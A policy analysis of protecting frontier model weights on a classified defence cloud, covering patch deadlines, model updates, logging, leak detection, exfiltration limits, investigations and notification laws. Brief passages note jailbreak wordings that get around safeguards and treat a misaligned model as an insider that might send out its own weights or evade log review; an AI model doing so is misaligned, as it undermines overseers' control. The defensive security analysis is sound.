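GPUStack is an open-source program that runs AI models across several machines, using vLLM or a similar engine. Cornelißen (2026), in *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin*, describes it as an obvious choice for teams that host their own models for privacy. An advisory of 31 July 2026 described a flaw in GPUStack, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a person without an account become an administrator and run code. Cornelißen says version 2.2.0 was the first to fix it.

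The flaw had been public for 101 days when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies' systems, added it on 9 November to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Lee (2026) reported in *Weekly Security Brief* that civilian agencies had until 12 November to deal with it.

The short deadline matches CISA's June directive, which sets deadlines by risk. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide to the directive by the security company Tenable, describes the main tiers.

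| Type of flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, and it gives total control of the system | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Not known to be exploited, but the system is publicly exposed, the attack can be automated and it gives total control | 3 days |
| Most other flaws that attackers already exploit, and several other risky combinations | 14 days |
| Lower-risk combinations, such as an automated attack that gives partial control of an unexposed system | 60 days |
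| None of the risk factors | The next scheduled upgrade |

None of these deadlines applies to the Secret network in the example. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) excludes national security systems and some other military and intelligence systems, for which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set their own rules. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the directive also doesn't bind contractors directly, although agencies have to review whether their contracts need changes. The defence agency could write the same deadlines into its contract with the host.

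If it did, the air gap would not give the host extra time to fix the worst flaws. The first row of the table applies whether or not the system is publicly exposed, so an isolated civilian network running GPUStack would also have had three days. This is sensible, because an air gap does not stop people who already have access. A technician without permission to open the weights could use a published flaw to become an administrator. Another vLLM flaw, which vuln.today listed in October, let anyone who could send the model a request crash it for everybody else, and every user of the Secret service can send it requests.

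Suppose the host sends a batch of updates across every 90 days and takes 30 days to review and install each batch. A fix released at a random time waits 45 days on average for the next batch, so it reaches the servers after 75 days on average and 120 days at worst. If GPUStack's fix was available on the day of the advisory, this host would have installed it by 14 October on average, well before CISA listed the flaw, and by 28 November at worst.

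Weekly batches with a two-day review would cut the average delay to five and a half days and the worst case to nine. That is fast for an isolated network, but the host would still miss a three-day deadline about six times out of seven. Urgent fixes therefore need a separate route, with a courier or diode available at any time and reviewers on call.

Organisations with internet connections are often slow too. According to Verizon figures that Tenable quotes, the median time to fully fix a flaw has risen to 43 days, and in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before.

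### More flaws and less time

There are now many urgent fixes. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counts 75 CISA remediation deadlines that fell due in the 60 days before 5 December 2026. Microsoft's monthly update in November fixed more than 1,000 flaws, according to a headline in Security NEXT's *米当局、悪用確認脆弱性4件に注意喚起* (2026). CISA warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

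Software that connects users to AI models has been a frequent target. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to models from several suppliers, which an agency might use to avoid depending on one. Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that attackers exploited a flaw in it within days of its disclosure in April 2026. CISA added that flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in May, and others in June, September and November. The inference engine vLLM does not appear among the suppliers in 0dayNews' *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Tracker*, which copies CISA's catalogue. A host that patched only the inference engine would have missed the AI software that attackers were exploiting.

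CISA's catalogue also has gaps. The security firm VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, and recorded attacks on five new flaws within 24 hours after they were given official numbers on 8 November. Baines (2026) noted in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that CISA had listed none of them by 4 December. A contract that counts the time allowed for patching only from CISA's listing could let the host wait while attacks are under way.

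Sometimes no patch is available. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) described a critical flaw in LMCache, an add-on for vLLM, that had no fix. The flaw was dangerous only where other machines could reach LMCache over a network, so a host could protect itself by blocking those connections. Like many temporary measures, this would not require a cross-domain transfer.

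When CISA tried its tiers at one large civilian agency, more than 60% of the cases could wait until the next upgrade and only 1% fell into the three-day group. If the proportions on a Secret network are similar, very few cases would need the urgent route.

Hosts also have a new reason to fix flaws faster on their unclassified clouds. FedRAMP (2026) announced in June that its new rules on finding and fixing flaws would become mandatory on 7 December 2026, because monthly scanning was no longer enough. Hosts can get a grace period until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules. The rules do not govern IL6, but the host's Secret cloud should be a close copy of its commercial one, so a fix already tested in the commercial cloud should need less work in the Secret one.

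The check for intruders could put the developer's weights at risk. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance is to preserve evidence that would be lost when a machine loses power, including the contents of memory, before applying the patch. On a server running the model, the saved memory may contain readable weights, as a crash record may. The host would have to encrypt that file, add it to the register of copies and destroy it after the investigation.

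### Why a new model needs new tests

A software patch usually changes a small part of a program, so engineers can read the changed lines, work out what they affect and repeat the relevant tests. Training changes weights throughout the model, and comparing the old and new files shows which weights differ but not how the model's behavior will change. For example, a version trained to refuse fewer legitimate medical questions might also have become worse at translating Russian. A new version is therefore a replacement rather than a patch and needs its own tests, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded for Claude.

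Even a large test leaves some doubt. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen test questions without a serious error, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. An agency that asks 10,000 questions a day could still get ten serious errors daily. This estimate also holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones, which is hard to arrange if the developer designs the test and may not see the agency's work.

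The agency must decide whether the system is still secure enough to operate with a new model, and whether the model is good enough for the agency's work. If the new weights run on the same servers with the same software, the authorising official can rely on most of the existing security evidence. A larger model that needs new accelerators or different inference software calls for a more thorough review. Earlier tests provide very little evidence about whether the new model is good enough for the agency's work. An agency could shorten the process by agreeing in advance which changes reopen the security approval and by keeping a standard set of classified test questions ready.

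Replacing the model also puts more weights at risk for a while. The host must keep the old model for rollback until the agency trusts the new one, so each site holds two terabytes of weights instead of one. Running the two models side by side to compare their answers takes roughly twice the accelerators.

Some faults in a model need a fix before a replacement is ready. If users discover a wording that reliably gets around the model's safeguards, the developer may need weeks or months to train a better version, and the agency then has to test it. In the meantime, the developer can adjust a safety filter, or the agency can change the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. These changes are much quicker, but they leave the fault in the model and may block legitimate work.

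### Who should be able to push a fix

A developer that can install updates quickly can fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, but can also change how the model behaves during an operation. A developer without that ability must leave known vulnerabilities unpatched until someone else acts. Emil Michael feared that a developer would change a model during an operation, but unpatched vulnerabilities were the more likely danger on the Pentagon's classified systems because Anthropic could not change a deployed model.

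The conflict is much smaller when the four kinds of update are considered separately. The operating system, firmware and open-source inference software come from other suppliers, and the host can install their fixes without giving the developer any access. New weights are too large a change to install without testing, and there is seldom a security reason to hurry. If the developer supplies its own inference software, it has to provide the fixes, but the host can still install them.

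The two aims conflict most over safety filters. The developer may need to change a filter within hours to stop a new form of misuse, but the same change could make the model refuse to discuss a target. The parties could first run each new filter in a recording mode that marks the requests it would have blocked. The agency would check those requests before letting the filter block anything. The risk scores on the Pentagon's version of Claude already worked much like this. Only the agency could decide to skip the trial period, which it could do for a dangerous and obvious misuse.

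The developer can fairly object to leaving the rest to the host, because inference software handles readable weights and a malicious or careless update could send them somewhere else. The developer should be able to check such an update, but letting it delay the update indefinitely would be dangerous. If the developer, the host and the agency each took two days to approve a fix, one after another, approval would take six days even if the fix were due in three. Under joint custody, the host should be able to apply urgent fixes once the agency agrees, with the developer receiving the details at the same time. The key manager would need to accept that approval too. Full government control avoids the delay only if the agency employs people who can maintain inference software.

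Whether developers need more power to push updates depends largely on how long updates take now. Outsiders would need four dates for each update to judge this: when the supplier released it, when it reached the classified network, when the agency approved it and when the last server began running it. Once a year, the Pentagon could publish the median delay and the delay for the slowest tenth of updates, separately for urgent security fixes, filters and new models, along with the number of updates it rejected or rolled back. These yearly figures would reveal little about any one site.

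If urgent fixes already reach every server within three days, developers have no good security argument for direct access. If fixes take two months, the dates would show which step is slow. More frequent transfers would address a long wait to reach the high side, and more reviewers would address a long wait for approval. The developer would need to solve only delays in obtaining the fix itself, which it could do without being able to install anything.

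## Who keeps the logs, detects a leak and investigates it

Even after a flaw is patched, somebody has to find out whether a thief had already used it. The evidence is in logs, the records of who did what and when on computers and in buildings. Several organisations hold the useful logs for the trillion-parameter model, which the host sells to the defence agency as a finished service.

| Record | What it could reveal | Who probably holds it |
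|---|---|---|
| Key use | A request to decrypt the weights from an unexpected machine | Whoever runs the key manager |
| File reads | Someone copying the weights from storage | Host |
| Administrator sessions | A technician logging in to a model server without a work order | Host |
| Device connections | A portable drive in a server's port | Host |
| Outbound traffic | A large or steady flow of data leaving the servers | Host inside its cloud; the Pentagon's cybersecurity provider at the connection to the agency |
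| Door access | Who was in the server room at the time | Host, or the agency on government premises |

No party sees all the logs. The host comes closest, but it may not see records of key use if another party runs the key manager. The agency knows what its own users do but not what the host's technicians do. Anthropic's lack of access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems suggests that the developer may see nothing.

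A leak may show up only when logs are compared. Suppose the model runs on eight servers, each server reads the whole file from storage when it starts, and the host restarts them all twice a month for patches. The storage log should show 16 complete reads a month, and the key manager's log should show 16 releases of the data key. If there are 17 reads and 16 releases, somebody has read the file without loading the model. The door record may show that a technician was in the room at the time. If three organisations hold these records and never compare them, nobody will notice the mismatch.

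This comparison would miss a thief who copies readable weights from a running server's memory, because that requires no new file read or key release. The only likely traces are administrator sessions, device connections and outbound traffic.

A technician with enough access might also edit the logs. To prevent this, the host could send each log entry straight to a store that the agency controls. It could also give the developer a daily checksum of the logs, which would not reveal their contents but would no longer match if somebody changed an old entry. The checksum would not expose the removal of an entry before the host computed that day's checksum.

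### Detecting a theft by its size

A theft over a network should stand out because the weights are so large. Suppose the agency's staff ask 10,000 questions a day and the average answer is 4,000 bytes, or roughly 700 words. The model then sends out 40 megabytes a day, so the one-terabyte file equals 25,000 days of answers, or about 68 years' worth. An alarm set at several times the usual daily volume would catch anyone who tried to copy the file quickly.

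An alarm is useful only if somebody responds in time. Thiergart and colleagues want weight enclaves to have a hardware limit on outgoing data, which would make a theft take too long even if nobody noticed it.

| Limit on all outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Time if the thief first compresses each weight to half a byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
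| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

Compression of this kind usually reduces a model's quality only slightly, so the host should plan for the shorter times. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic through all the exits. If four links each allowed one megabit per second, a thief could send the full terabyte in about 23 days.

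The SL5 draft does not set a number for the limit, since it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the organisation expects. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send out. That holds for a chatbot but may not hold for a model that writes software all day. If the agency's work produced 10 gigabytes of output a day, the average flow would be about 0.93 megabits per second, and the weights would equal only 100 days of ordinary traffic. A limit of one megabit per second would then slow the agency's work at busy times, and a higher limit would let a thief take the weights out faster.

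The draft suggests ways to reduce the flow, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. It also calls for exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out, and monitoring for steganography, which is hiding data inside ordinary-looking files.

A low bandwidth limit would also help investigators, because the host could feasibly record everything that leaves. A link limited to one megabit per second can carry at most about four terabytes in a year, whereas a year of recordings from a one-gigabit-per-second link could fill nearly 4,000 terabytes.

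None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Copying a terabyte to a fast drive takes about half an hour. The limit might also make drives more common, because large legitimate transfers would have to use them. To stop this kind of theft, the host has to block unused ports, count its drives and search people on the way out.

The draft also treats the model as a possible insider threat, since a misaligned model might try to send out its own weights. An agency should therefore not rely on the hosted model to review logs about itself.

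### The theft of US officials' email in 2023

The best-documented case of a customer noticing a break-in before its cloud company did involves email, not model weights. It is described in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that studied major cyber incidents. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read mailboxes on Microsoft's cloud at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

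The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used it to sign tokens, digital passes that prove a user has logged in, so the hackers could issue their own. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the hackers use it to open government mailboxes too.

The State Department's security team had written an alert rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that compared the programs opening the department's mailboxes with those that normally did. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the new alerts could have been dismissed as normal activity, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft took another ten days to work out that the hackers were forging tokens.

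Victims without the premium licence could not use the better log to investigate earlier activity. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that hackers had read its email, but Microsoft had not collected the earlier data and could only turn on the better log from then on. Microsoft first dated the break-in at Commerce to 21 June, but audit logs it later supplied put the date at 6 June. British victims also lacked the log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not check what Microsoft told it. Following Microsoft's early advice, the centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which were unrelated to the attack.

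Microsoft never found out how the hackers got the key. It investigated 46 theories, but it had no logs of the theft. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash record. It soon realised it had no evidence that any crash record contained the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board.

The signing key is a closer parallel to model weights than the emails are. It was the supplier's own secret, and hackers copied it without leaving a trace the supplier could find. Microsoft suspects that they obtained it through a 2021 break-in, about two years before they used it. The theft of model weights could likewise go undetected for years.

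In one respect, weights should be easier to watch than email. Many programs have a good reason to open a mailbox, but only the software that runs the model needs to read the weights, so a rule for weights could be much simpler than Big Yellow Taxi, the State Department's rule for email. A developer knows enough to write one. But the State Department could write its rule only because it had the log, and the developer probably won't have the log on a classified network.

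The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies record all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers the logs free of charge for at least six months. It also wanted companies to keep logs for systems that hold important keys for as long as each key is in use and for two years afterwards, and suggested ten years or more for some valuable logs. A developer would get the free logs only if the host counted it as the customer, but when the host sells the model as a finished service, the customer is the agency.

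### What the logging rules now require

Civilian agencies no longer need the premium licence to get the expanded logs. Early in 2024 CISA announced that Microsoft would give all of them access and keep the logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. CISA (2025) then published a guide to using the logs to detect intruders.

The White House budget office replaced its general logging rules for agencies on 22 May 2026. The 2021 rules had proved too demanding. Government auditors found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed a deadline under them (Federal News Network, *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements*, 2026). In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), the office's director, Vought, tells agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Agencies must also record who opens, changes or destroys data, and give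 logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a suspected break-in. The rules also cover systems that companies run for an agency.

The memo is inconsistent about the six-month minimum. Agencies must reach the "Advanced" grade on the scale in its appendix, but that grade requires logs to be searchable for only three months, so an agency could reach it without meeting the minimum.

The Secret network in the example falls outside these rules, which exclude national security systems. The defence agency could put the same requirements in its contract with the host, but a year is too short a time to keep logs about weights. If a thief waited as long as Microsoft thinks the email hackers did, the host would have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it. Storage cost is a poor reason to delete the logs, because at 1,000 relevant events a day and one kilobyte per event, ten years of records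 of file reads, key use and door access would take up less than four gigabytes.

CISA warned in its August 2026 guidance that a log may not help investigators if it arrives late, lacks detail or has unreliable timestamps, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Timestamps matter especially when investigators compare records from different systems. For example, if the clock on the door system is 20 minutes slow, they may suspect the wrong technician.

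### A suspected leak on a Secret network

Suppose the host compares its records at the end of the month and finds the seventeenth read. The storage log records it at 2:10 on a Sunday morning, when one technician was in the room. The host's security team tells the agency and the Pentagon's cybersecurity provider, and the contract and federal rules determine who else must be told and how soon.

The host has to contain the leak before anyone knows what happened. It can suspend the technician's account and badge, block portable drives and ask the key manager to stop releasing the data key. The model can keep running, because its servers already have the weights in memory. If data is still leaving, the host should immediately cut the connection carrying it. Otherwise it should hesitate before switching anything off, since that would erase the servers' memory, including any traces of the thief's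 software. British investigators faced the same choice in 2023, when they had to decide whether to disable the compromised email system or leave it on to study the attack.

Investigators then make forensic images, which are exact copies of a machine's drives or memory. The Pentagon's procurement rules, known as DFARS, require the host to help. The DFARS clause *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), still in force in May 2026, requires a cloud contractor that discovers an incident to preserve images of all the affected systems it knows of, along with relevant monitoring data and recorded traffic. The contractor must keep this material for at least 90 days after reporting the incident, so that the Pentagon has time to request it or decline it.

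A separate clause, DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), counts a breach of security policy as a compromise if someone *may* have copied information to an unauthorised device, so investigators don't have to prove the copying first. The Pentagon kept this clause when it reorganised its cybersecurity rules, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*.

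The 90-day duty covers only the data that still exists when the host discovers the incident. If the host keeps recorded traffic for 30 days and discovers a theft 60 days after it happens, the recordings from the day of the theft are gone. The preserved images may contain the weights, so they belong in the register of copies.

Several organisations would then investigate, each with its own question. The table gives the likely division of the work.

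| Organisation | Main question | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Is the leak still going on? | Contains it and preserves the evidence |
| Agency, with the Pentagon's cybersecurity provider | What did the thief reach, and can the system keep running? | Leads the technical investigation |
| Defence counterintelligence | Did someone with a clearance break the rules? | Interviews staff and reviews clearances |
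| FBI | Was this a crime or the work of a foreign state? | Leads if the evidence points to espionage or theft of trade secrets |

The host should not lead the investigation, because the technician is its employee and it would much rather find that a script was faulty than that the technician was a thief. In 2023, Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it could confirm more details of a break-in, which supports this view. The host also can't keep investigators out. A DoD (2015) rule implements a law requiring cleared defence contractors to give Pentagon staff access to equipment and information after a network break-in.

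Government investigators can also demand evidence from outsiders. In 2023 they served a legal demand on a US company that had rented a server to the hackers, and obtained a copy of the server's disk. Neither a host nor a developer could have forced the company to hand over the copy.

But the government also needs the supplier's help. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Microsoft had been critically important to its understanding of the attack. CISA could reproduce only part of the attack because it did not have the stolen key. If weights were stolen, the developer would have much of the equivalent knowledge. It could explain whether a software update might have caused the extra read, whether a thief who got 60% of the file could do anything with it, and what other software the thief would need. Under full government control, the agency would have to answer these questions alone.

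The developer's employees need security clearances to help on a Secret network. A government official also has to agree that they have a *need to know*, meaning that their work requires the information. The agency can refuse on that ground even if an employee has a Top Secret clearance. The company needs a clearance too, and Anthropic's took 18 months. A developer that applied on the day the host reported a leak might get its clearance more than a year after the 90 days ended.

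The contract could solve this by naming two or three of the developer's cleared employees in advance and stating that they have a need to know about any suspected theft of the weights. The agency could limit their access to the storage, key and door records, which do not contain its users' questions. How much they could tell their managers would depend on how the government classified the findings.

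### When the copy turns up outside

The first sign of a theft may come from outside the network, perhaps years later, when somebody offers the model for sale or a rival's service starts giving answers suspiciously similar to the model's. The developer is the party most likely to recognise such a sign.

If the developer can get the file, it can compare checksums, which match only if the thief has changed nothing. Fine-tuning changes the checksum but barely changes most of the weights, so the developer could pick a million positions at random and compare the weights there with its own. The correlation should usually be within about 0.002 of zero for two unrelated models and close to one for a lightly altered copy. A careful thief could defeat this test by rearranging parts of the model in ways that do not affect its answers, and the developer would have to undo the rearrangement before comparing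 the weights.

Recognising a model is harder if the developer can only send it questions. Suppose the developer knows 20 unusual questions to which its model gives distinctive answers, and an unrelated model would match each one by chance one time in ten. If the matches are independent, the chance of matching all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Matching all 20 would nearly rule out coincidence, but it would not prove theft. The suspect service might be forwarding questions to the developer's own paid service, which the developer could check by looking for the questions in its logs. Or the suspect service's owner might have trained a different model on the answers from the developer's model, which is much harder to rule out.

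Every copy of the same weights is identical, so even a certain match doesn't identify the site that leaked. A special government version narrows the search, because a leaked copy almost certainly came from a government deployment or the developer's own systems. The Pentagon, for example, has used dedicated models called Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

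A developer could also mark each site's copy by slightly changing a few thousand of the trillion weights, too little to affect the answers. Each copy would then need its own checksum and signature. Finding a mark in a leaked model would be strong evidence of which site the copy came from, but failing to find one would mean very little, because a thief could blur the mark by compressing or retraining the model.

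The developer's evidence is normally unclassified at first, so it can move to the Secret side fairly easily. The developer would give the FBI or the agency's security office its comparison of the two models, the date it delivered that version, and the site's mark if it had found one. A cleared employee could carry the material in, or the host could send it through the data diode that brings in updates. Investigators would search the logs from the delivery date to the day the copy appeared. If they had a mark, they could start with a single site's storage log and door records, provided the host still had them. Otherwise, they might have to search years of records at every site that had the model.

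## Who must notify whom when weights are exposed

A host that suspects a leak must start notifying people long before investigators know what happened. Several laws and contract clauses set deadlines, but most protect government data, investors or public safety. In the trillion-parameter example, none of them requires the host or the agency to notify the developer.

The table shows notification duties as of December 2026. The last column shows whether the theft of weights must be reported even if no government data is lost and nobody is hurt.

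| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for the first report | Do stolen weights alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's 2026 rules, Class D (formerly High) | Actual or likely harm to the confidentiality or integrity of agencies' data | Host | FedRAMP and affected agencies | 15 minutes, or 1 hour if the effect is small | No |
| FedRAMP's older rule, during the transition | Suspected or confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the service | Host | Affected customers, agencies, FedRAMP and sometimes CISA | 1 hour | Probably |
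| Pentagon clause on covered defence information | Cyber incident on an unclassified system that holds such information | Contractor | Pentagon | 72 hours | Probably, on such a system |
| Pentagon clause on cloud services | Cyber incident related to the service | Host | Pentagon | None stated | Probably |
| Cleared-contractor rule (32 CFR Part 117) | Cyber incident on an approved classified system | Cleared contractor | Pentagon | Immediately | Probably |
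| Critical-infrastructure reporting law (CIRCIA) | Qualifying cyber incident | Covered companies | CISA | 72 hours, once the final rule takes effect | Not settled |
| Securities disclosure rule | Material cybersecurity incident | Company with publicly traded securities | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days | Yes, if material |
| California's SB 53 | Weight theft that results in death or injury, and some other events | Developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |
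| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Large developer | New York's AI oversight office | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft | Developer that has signed | EU AI Office | 5 days | Yes |

### Cloud services for unclassified work

FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* sets the shortest deadline. A host with a Class D certification must send its first report of a serious incident within 15 minutes, and then an update within three hours. The deadline depends on how badly the incident could affect agencies, and a host that doesn't promptly estimate this must assume the most severe effect.

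The host has to report only incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, "federal customer data", which FedRAMP (2026) limits to data that federal agencies own. Weights that belong to the developer fall outside that definition, so their theft alone does not start the 15-minute deadline. A version that an agency had fine-tuned and owned might count as federal customer data. The host must notify only federal entities. The definition of an agency also leaves out government-owned defence laboratories that contractors operate, such as Los Alamos.

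The older rule, FedRAMP's *Incident Communication*, was better for developers. It gives the host an hour to report any suspected loss of confidentiality in the service as a whole, and requires it to tell affected customers too. FedRAMP counted other approved cloud companies among those customers, so a developer that sold its own approved service from the host's machines could expect to hear within the hour that its weights might have leaked.

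That protection is about to end. FedRAMP proposed the change in April 2026, mainly to replace the uniform one-hour deadline with deadlines that depend on severity, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026). Rev5 hosts must adopt the new rules by 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June. FedRAMP still recommends that hosts share information about their services with other cloud companies that have a direct interest, but does not require it.

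### Defence contracts and classified systems

The Secret cloud in the example follows the Pentagon's rules instead. The DFARS clause on cloud services requires the host to report every cyber incident related to the service, but sets no deadline. The best-known Pentagon rule, a 72-hour deadline that runs from the discovery of a cyber incident, does not cover the example. It comes from the DFARS clause on covered defence information, which applies to contractors' unclassified systems.

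The cleared-contractor rule fills that gap for companies that hold facility clearances. They must immediately report a cyber incident on an approved classified system to the Pentagon. Under a separate duty, they must report the suspected loss of classified information, and they must promptly report possible espionage to the FBI. Immediate reporting is stricter than a 72-hour deadline, but a host can still argue about when an odd log entry became an incident.

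These rules define a cyber incident broadly enough to include harm to any information on the system, regardless of who owns it, so weights probably count. However, the definitions refer to actions taken through computer networks. They clearly cover a technician who logs in and copies the one-terabyte file, but may not cover one who pulls a drive out of a rack. The host would probably have to report the missing drive anyway, because a drive from a Secret system may hold classified information. The duty would be less certain if the drive held only weights that nobody had classified.

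### Critical infrastructure and investors

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies do not yet have to report under it. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. CISA held town halls in June 2026 to gather more comments (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

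Once CISA's rule takes effect, a covered company will have to report a qualifying incident to the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. The 2024 proposal counted a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems as a qualifying incident, which could well cover the theft of a frontier model's weights. But many commenters asked CISA to narrow the rule, so it is still unclear whether the final version will cover weights, or which developers and hosts it will bind.

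The securities rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, is already in force. A company with publicly traded securities must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. If disclosure would put national security or public safety at substantial risk, the attorney general can postpone it for 30 days, then for another 30. In extraordinary cases, the attorney general can postpone it for a final 60 days on national security grounds. Any further delay needs an order from the SEC.

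The theft of a developer's best model would very likely be material to the developer, but it might not be material to a large cloud host unless the host stood to lose its government business. It is also unclear whose incident it would be, because the rule covers systems that a company owns or uses. A developer that rents accelerators plainly uses them, but one that has delivered its model to an agency may not be "using" the Secret cloud at all. The SEC refused to exempt incidents on other companies' systems, but it does not expect a company to look for them outside its normal channels, so a developer with no channel into the Secret network would have little to disclose.

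### AI laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report "critical safety incidents". Weight theft counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, and a California State Assembly committee analysis has the same definition.

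An injury might come months after the theft, when somebody uses the stolen model in an attack. The developer would then have 15 days to report the incident after discovering it, which would require connecting the attack with the stolen copy. SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for warning the police or another suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but read literally, this applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. A developer that feared a thief was about to use its weights in a first attack would therefore have no clear duty under SB 53 to warn anyone. The state also accepts reports from the public, so a host could send one, but SB 53 does not require it to.

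The first version of New York's RAISE Act was broader than California's law, covering "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release" and several other ways of losing control of weights. An event qualified without injury if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals that version. The new definition matches California's and requires death or bodily injury, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

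The remaining difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York instead of 15 days. According to the governor's signing memo, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The memo also lets a developer state the limits of what it knows about models that others have modified, which would help if an agency had fine-tuned the leaked copy. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a presidential order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

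The EU is the exception, because there the theft of weights is enough to trigger a report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. If details are missing, they report what they know and note the gaps (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show compliance in other ways.

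The AI Act excludes AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion's effect on a theft from a Pentagon server is less clear, because it refers to systems, whereas the Code deals with models. If the developer sells the same model to European businesses, the stolen weights underlie a product that the Act covers, and the developer would be wise to report the theft. A version made only for defence, like Anthropic's Claude Gov, seems to fall outside the Act.

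### Whether anyone has to tell the developer

As of December 2026, the older FedRAMP rule comes closest to giving developers a right to be told when weights are exposed, but it does not cover classified systems and hosts are about to stop using it. Otherwise, notification duties depend almost entirely on contracts.

The 72-hour clause lets the Pentagon share a contractor's report with organisations whose missions the incident may affect, and with those that could help to diagnose it. A developer could qualify on both counts, but it cannot require the Pentagon to share the report. If the developer is the prime contractor and the host is its subcontractor, the host must also give the developer the number that the Pentagon assigned to its report. The developer would then know that an incident had occurred, but would not have the details.

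For ordinary clouds, the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 gives cloud companies 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning of a significant incident. Where appropriate, they must also tell the recipients of their services if the incident is likely to disrupt those services. A developer that rents machines is a recipient, but the cloud company may not have to tell it about stolen weights, because copying a file doesn't disrupt the service. Governments can also exempt companies' defence work from these duties.

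Developers that sign the EU Code must provide clear channels through which users and other third parties can report incidents to them. A host could use these channels to warn a developer, but this provision doesn't require it to, and a host would be unlikely to use an ordinary web form to report a problem on a Secret network.

Standard cloud contracts require the host to notify its customer of a breach. Microsoft's data protection addendum has long required the company to do so "promptly and without undue delay" when customer data is breached, and it defines that data to include software and files the customer provides. This should cover a developer's weights if the developer rents the machines, but if the agency is the customer, the notice goes to the agency. AWS makes a similar promise in its data processing addendum but defines customer data there as personal data, so a developer could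 not rely on it for weights even if it held the account. Large developers can presumably negotiate better terms.

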